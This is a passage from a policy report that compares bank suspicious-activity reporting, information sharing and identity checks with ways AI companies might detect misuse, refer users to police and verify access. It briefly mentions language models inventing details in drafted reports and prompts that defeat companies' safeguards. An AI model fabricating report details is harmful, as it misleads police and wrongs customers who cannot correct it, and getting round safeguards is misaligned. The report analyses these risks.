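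FinCEN also publishes alerts about particular threats, each with a key term for banks to include in any related SAR. Banks filed about 2,220 SARs with the key terms from the seven alerts it lists for fiscal 2024, out of 4.7 million SARs that year. Of these, 1,250 related to an alert on fraud involving a pandemic tax credit, and 70 to one on fentanyl. Some alerts came out late in the year, and banks may have filed relevant reports without the key term. Still, alerts appear to directly shape only a tiny part of what banks report.

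Britain's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, set up in 2015, goes further. Police bring live investigations to staff from large banks, who search their banks' records for the suspects and their associates. The National Crime Agency has said the taskforce supported more than 950 investigations and contributed to over 280 arrests and the seizure or freezing of £86 million. These self-reported figures don't show how many of the arrests police would have made anyway.

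This approach should produce fewer false alarms because the people searched are more likely to be offenders. If half of the people whom police name are offenders, 99.9% of those flagged by the detector in the earlier chatbot example would be offenders, compared with 1% when it screened everyone. The searches also intrude on far fewer people, but they mostly find people connected to someone the police already suspect. They may also lead to account closures, because police interest in a customer gives the bank a reason to drop the account, and the customer may never find out why.

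Customers can provide feedback too. In September 2026, American regulators issued a joint statement on what banks may tell customers. Banks still may not reveal that a SAR exists, but according to Morrison Foerster, they may ask about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money, and may say that a delay or account closure could relate to suspected fraud. The statement doesn't change the law, but it could help innocent customers if banks have been staying silent out of excessive caution. For example, someone who has just sold a house can explain a large deposit in one phone call.

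AI companies could ask police to send back a simple result for each referral, such as "dangerous", "not dangerous" or "could not tell". This would be little work for 200 referrals a quarter. The company could then see which kinds of conversation led police to a real threat and which led them to frighten someone harmless, such as a novelist. One risk is that the company would learn the outcome of a police inquiry into a named person, so it should delete each result after counting it. Another is that if police are quicker to call some groups dangerous, a detector trained on their answers would reproduce that bias.

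### Reports written by AI

Australia's experience shows what can happen when reports become easy to write. AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence unit and anti-money-laundering regulator, met several banks in late 2025 to urge more careful use of AI in writing suspicion reports, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it*. It reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, did not want large numbers of "low-quality" reports that contained plenty of data but little useful intelligence, and warned that banks might be filing in bulk to avoid penalties. The article's account of the meetings relies on industry sources and gives no count of AI-written reports.

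Takáts's model explains the worry, because cheaper reports lower a bank's threshold for filing just as higher fines do. If AI cut the cost of a report from $1,000 to $10, the threshold would fall as much as if the fine had risen a hundredfold.

AI can make a difference to whether banks file SARs, even though completing and filing reports accounted for only about 7% of SAR costs at the American banks that GAO studied. By the time staff have finished an investigation and the bank is deciding whether to file, it has already paid for most of the rest. The main remaining cost is writing the report, which AI reduces.

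AI may also make weak reports harder to recognize. The Law Commission found that about one in seven of the British reports it read did not show a suspicion. A language model asked to explain why the customer is suspicious would probably produce a plausible paragraph for most of those reports. It could also invent a detail, and the customer would have no chance to correct it.

AUSTRAC's *Cost to small business* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing in February, records an offer to ministers to reduce "the volume of reports that contribute little to overall intelligence outcomes". Yet the agency has also complained of too few reports. Its review of wealth managers found that 98% had filed none in 2025 and that three businesses had filed nearly two-thirds of the industry's total. Both complaints can be justified, because different industries can be at opposite ends of Takáts's curve.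 But a cautious compliance officer who hears both may well decide that filing is safer.

AUSTRAC's updated guide also tells businesses not to write reports in capital letters, partly because its software can misinterpret capitals as shouting and may fail to recognize names. This advice is useful for writing a report, but it doesn't help a bank decide whether to write one.

AI companies could easily have their own models draft police referrals, and would face the same temptation to send more of them. A referral containing the full conversation, including the chatbot's replies, would be harder to pad than a summary, but it would show police more of the user's private life.

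### Sharing between companies

An offender whom one bank drops can open an account at another. Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets American financial institutions voluntarily tell each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing without being sued for it. In fiscal 2024, more than 6,100 institutions had registered, and 1,693 mentioned the program in a combined 48,223 suspicious activity reports, about 1% of the total.

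That count misses an important benefit of sharing, which is that it can clear innocent customers. If one bank asks another about a payment and gets an innocent explanation, it may not file a SAR, and then the exchange isn't counted. So nobody can tell from the figures whether sharing clears more customers than it incriminates.

In June 2026, FinCEN clarified that the Section 314(b) information-sharing program covers suspected fraud. The U.S. Treasury's examples of what banks may share include security camera footage, internet addresses, logins from distant places, and large transfers to newly added payees. Banks may share in real time and face no set limit on the types of data, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud*. The law itself has not changed, so banks still may not reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR),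 and a later administration could rewrite the guidance. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the Bank Policy Institute welcomed the guidance but wants Congress to write the protection into law.

#### The Netherlands and Singapore

In 2020, five Dutch banks began a much more ambitious project, Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL), which replaced the names of business customers with codes and searched the banks' payments together. They hoped to find networks that no single bank could see, a task Project Aurora later simulated. But the Dutch data protection authority warned that a bill to support joint monitoring would make mass surveillance by banks possible. In 2024 the EU adopted rules that largely limited such sharing to higher-risk customers, and the banks wound TMNL down.

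The EU's restriction protects most customers' privacy, but it also removes much of the reason for pooling data. A launderer who spreads payments across five banks may look ordinary at each one, so none would class the customer as higher-risk. TMNL does not appear to have published figures on recall or false alarms that would show how much was lost.

Singapore's central bank launched a narrower system, COSMIC, in April 2024 with six large banks. It covers three risks: shell companies, the misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. A bank may share a customer's details only when the customer's warning signs reach a set threshold. The receiving bank is supposed to make its own assessment and let the customer explain before it ends the relationship. These are sensible protections against exclusion, but outcome data are needed to show whether banks reach independent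 conclusions.

#### Catching people who move, or copying mistakes

Suppose an AI company bans 10,000 users for fraud, 500 of them wrongly, and all 10,000 then sign up with a second company. If the second company copies the bans, it stops the 9,500 offenders at once, but it also shuts out the 500 innocent users. If every large provider does the same, those 500 lose access to all of them.

The second company could instead treat each ban as a tip and investigate. If its reviewers catch 95% of offenders and wrongly confirm 1% of innocent people, they ban 9,025 offenders and five innocent users. This assumes their mistakes are independent of the first company's. If the two shared errors as often as the AI judges studied by Hossain and colleagues, the reviewers would wrongly ban nearly 40 people.

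In practice, the second company may have little of its own to investigate, because someone who signed up yesterday has no history there. Its reviewers will be tempted to trust the first company's decision. They could instead allow the account and watch it more closely for a month, which would protect innocent users from a shared ban but reduce their privacy. Shared tips can also mislead the police, who may treat reports from two companies as independent evidence when the second company acted only on the first one's warning.

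AI companies can tell each other about methods of attack without naming any users. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. This is useful because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's, and it doesn't shut any user out. But it can't stop a banned user from moving to another company. For serious cases, companies could share a coded version of an email address or payment card, with the reason for the ban and an expiry date. They would also have to share successful appeals, or a user whom one company had cleared would remain under suspicion at the others.

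None of this would have stopped the attacker in Tumbler Ridge from opening a second account, since both accounts were with OpenAI. Lists of other companies' users will do little to help a company that can't recognize its own users when they return.

### Identity checks and graded access

In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the government, and in November it proposed changes to what banks must find out about the owners of their business customers. According to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), banks would no longer have to verify a business customer's owners each time it opens another account, a relief that FinCEN had already granted by order. The proposal also specifies what information banks must get about each owner, and according to the heading of WilmerHale's *FinCEN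 Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the changes relate partly to immigration status. Checking owners less often reduces paperwork and intrusion, but asking about immigration status could make banks warier of businesses owned by immigrants, including those in the country legally.

FinCEN has also withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying details on much smaller cross-border payments than current rules cover, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

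#### Checking who rents computing power

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They suggest a threshold based on the total number of calculations a customer runs, which cloud companies can work out from the chip-hours they already bill for. The government would define the profiles of high-risk customers that companies would have to report.

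This design avoids several problems with bank monitoring. Few customers train the largest models, so false alarms should be manageable. The cloud company does not need to read anyone's data, because it already knows how much computing each customer uses. It can also cut off access at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip. That is one reason Egan and Heim prefer targeted controls to a ban on Chinese customers.

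The computing threshold would need regular adjustment because better training methods let developers build a dangerous model with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold would miss more and more of the models it was meant to catch. The threshold for cash reports has the opposite problem, since it catches more transactions as prices rise. Customers could also split their work between cloud companies, much as people split cash deposits. Egan and Heim therefore want the companies to cooperate, and ask the government for guidance on how they can do so without breaking antitrust law.

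The Commerce Department proposed a version of this in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The idea has had no real test, because the department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. It would also do little about chatbot misuse, because it covers people who train models, not those who use them.

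#### Verified access to stronger models

AI companies have introduced identity checks of their own. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring some business customers to show government identification before using certain advanced models, and offered a less restricted version of GPT-5 to vetted life science organizations. In February 2026, it started a similar program for cybersecurity, in which people who defend computer systems can verify their identity to get fewer refusals.

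Such programs could greatly reduce false alarms. In an earlier example, one million users asked about a hazardous topic and 5,000 of them were offenders. Only 33% of the people flagged by a detector with a 1% false positive rate were offenders. If 900,000 of the innocent users verified themselves, but only 100 offenders did, 84% of the people the same detector flagged among the remaining users would be offenders, because offenders would make up about 5% of that group instead of 0.5%.

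The 100 verified offenders are a serious weakness, since they would face the fewest safeguards. An identity check doesn't reveal what someone intends to do with their access. A disgruntled laboratory worker would pass, and so might someone using a colleague's account. Companies would still need to monitor verified users, although they could set a higher threshold for flags and ask the user's employer about anything strange.

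Verification is also hardest on the 95,000 innocent people in this example who do not verify. They might include students, independent researchers, and people whose country's documents the company doesn't accept. Banks have long had this problem with asylum seekers. The company would probably trust these users less than before, because it would know that most of the honest users had verified. It could offer other ways to verify, such as a reference from an established researcher, and let people without identification keep ordinary access.

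Graded access at least limits the loss of privacy. If 1% of a billion users wanted the riskier capabilities, a company would need to identify ten million people and could leave the rest anonymous. Those identity records would still be a valuable target for thieves, especially if they could match the names to conversations. An outside service could check users' identity documents and tell the AI company only who had passed, without giving names, but then police could not learn a user's name from the company alone.

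#### What compulsory checks cost small firms

If governments made monitoring or identity checks compulsory, small AI companies would probably pay the most relative to their size. AUSTRAC's briefing gives official estimates of what businesses covered by Australia's anti-money-laundering rules would spend on compliance. Businesses with a turnover below 200,000 Australian dollars would spend about $6,020 a year, or at least 3% of turnover, while those with a turnover above $10 million would spend about $58,600, or less than 0.6%.

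AUSTRAC has published ready-made programs for small law firms, jewelers and similar businesses. It expects these to cut start-up costs from $4,460 to around $1,300, but most of the yearly cost would remain. Governments or large AI companies could similarly give small ones a free misuse detector. But if every small company used the same detector, a user wrongly flagged at one would probably be flagged at all of them.
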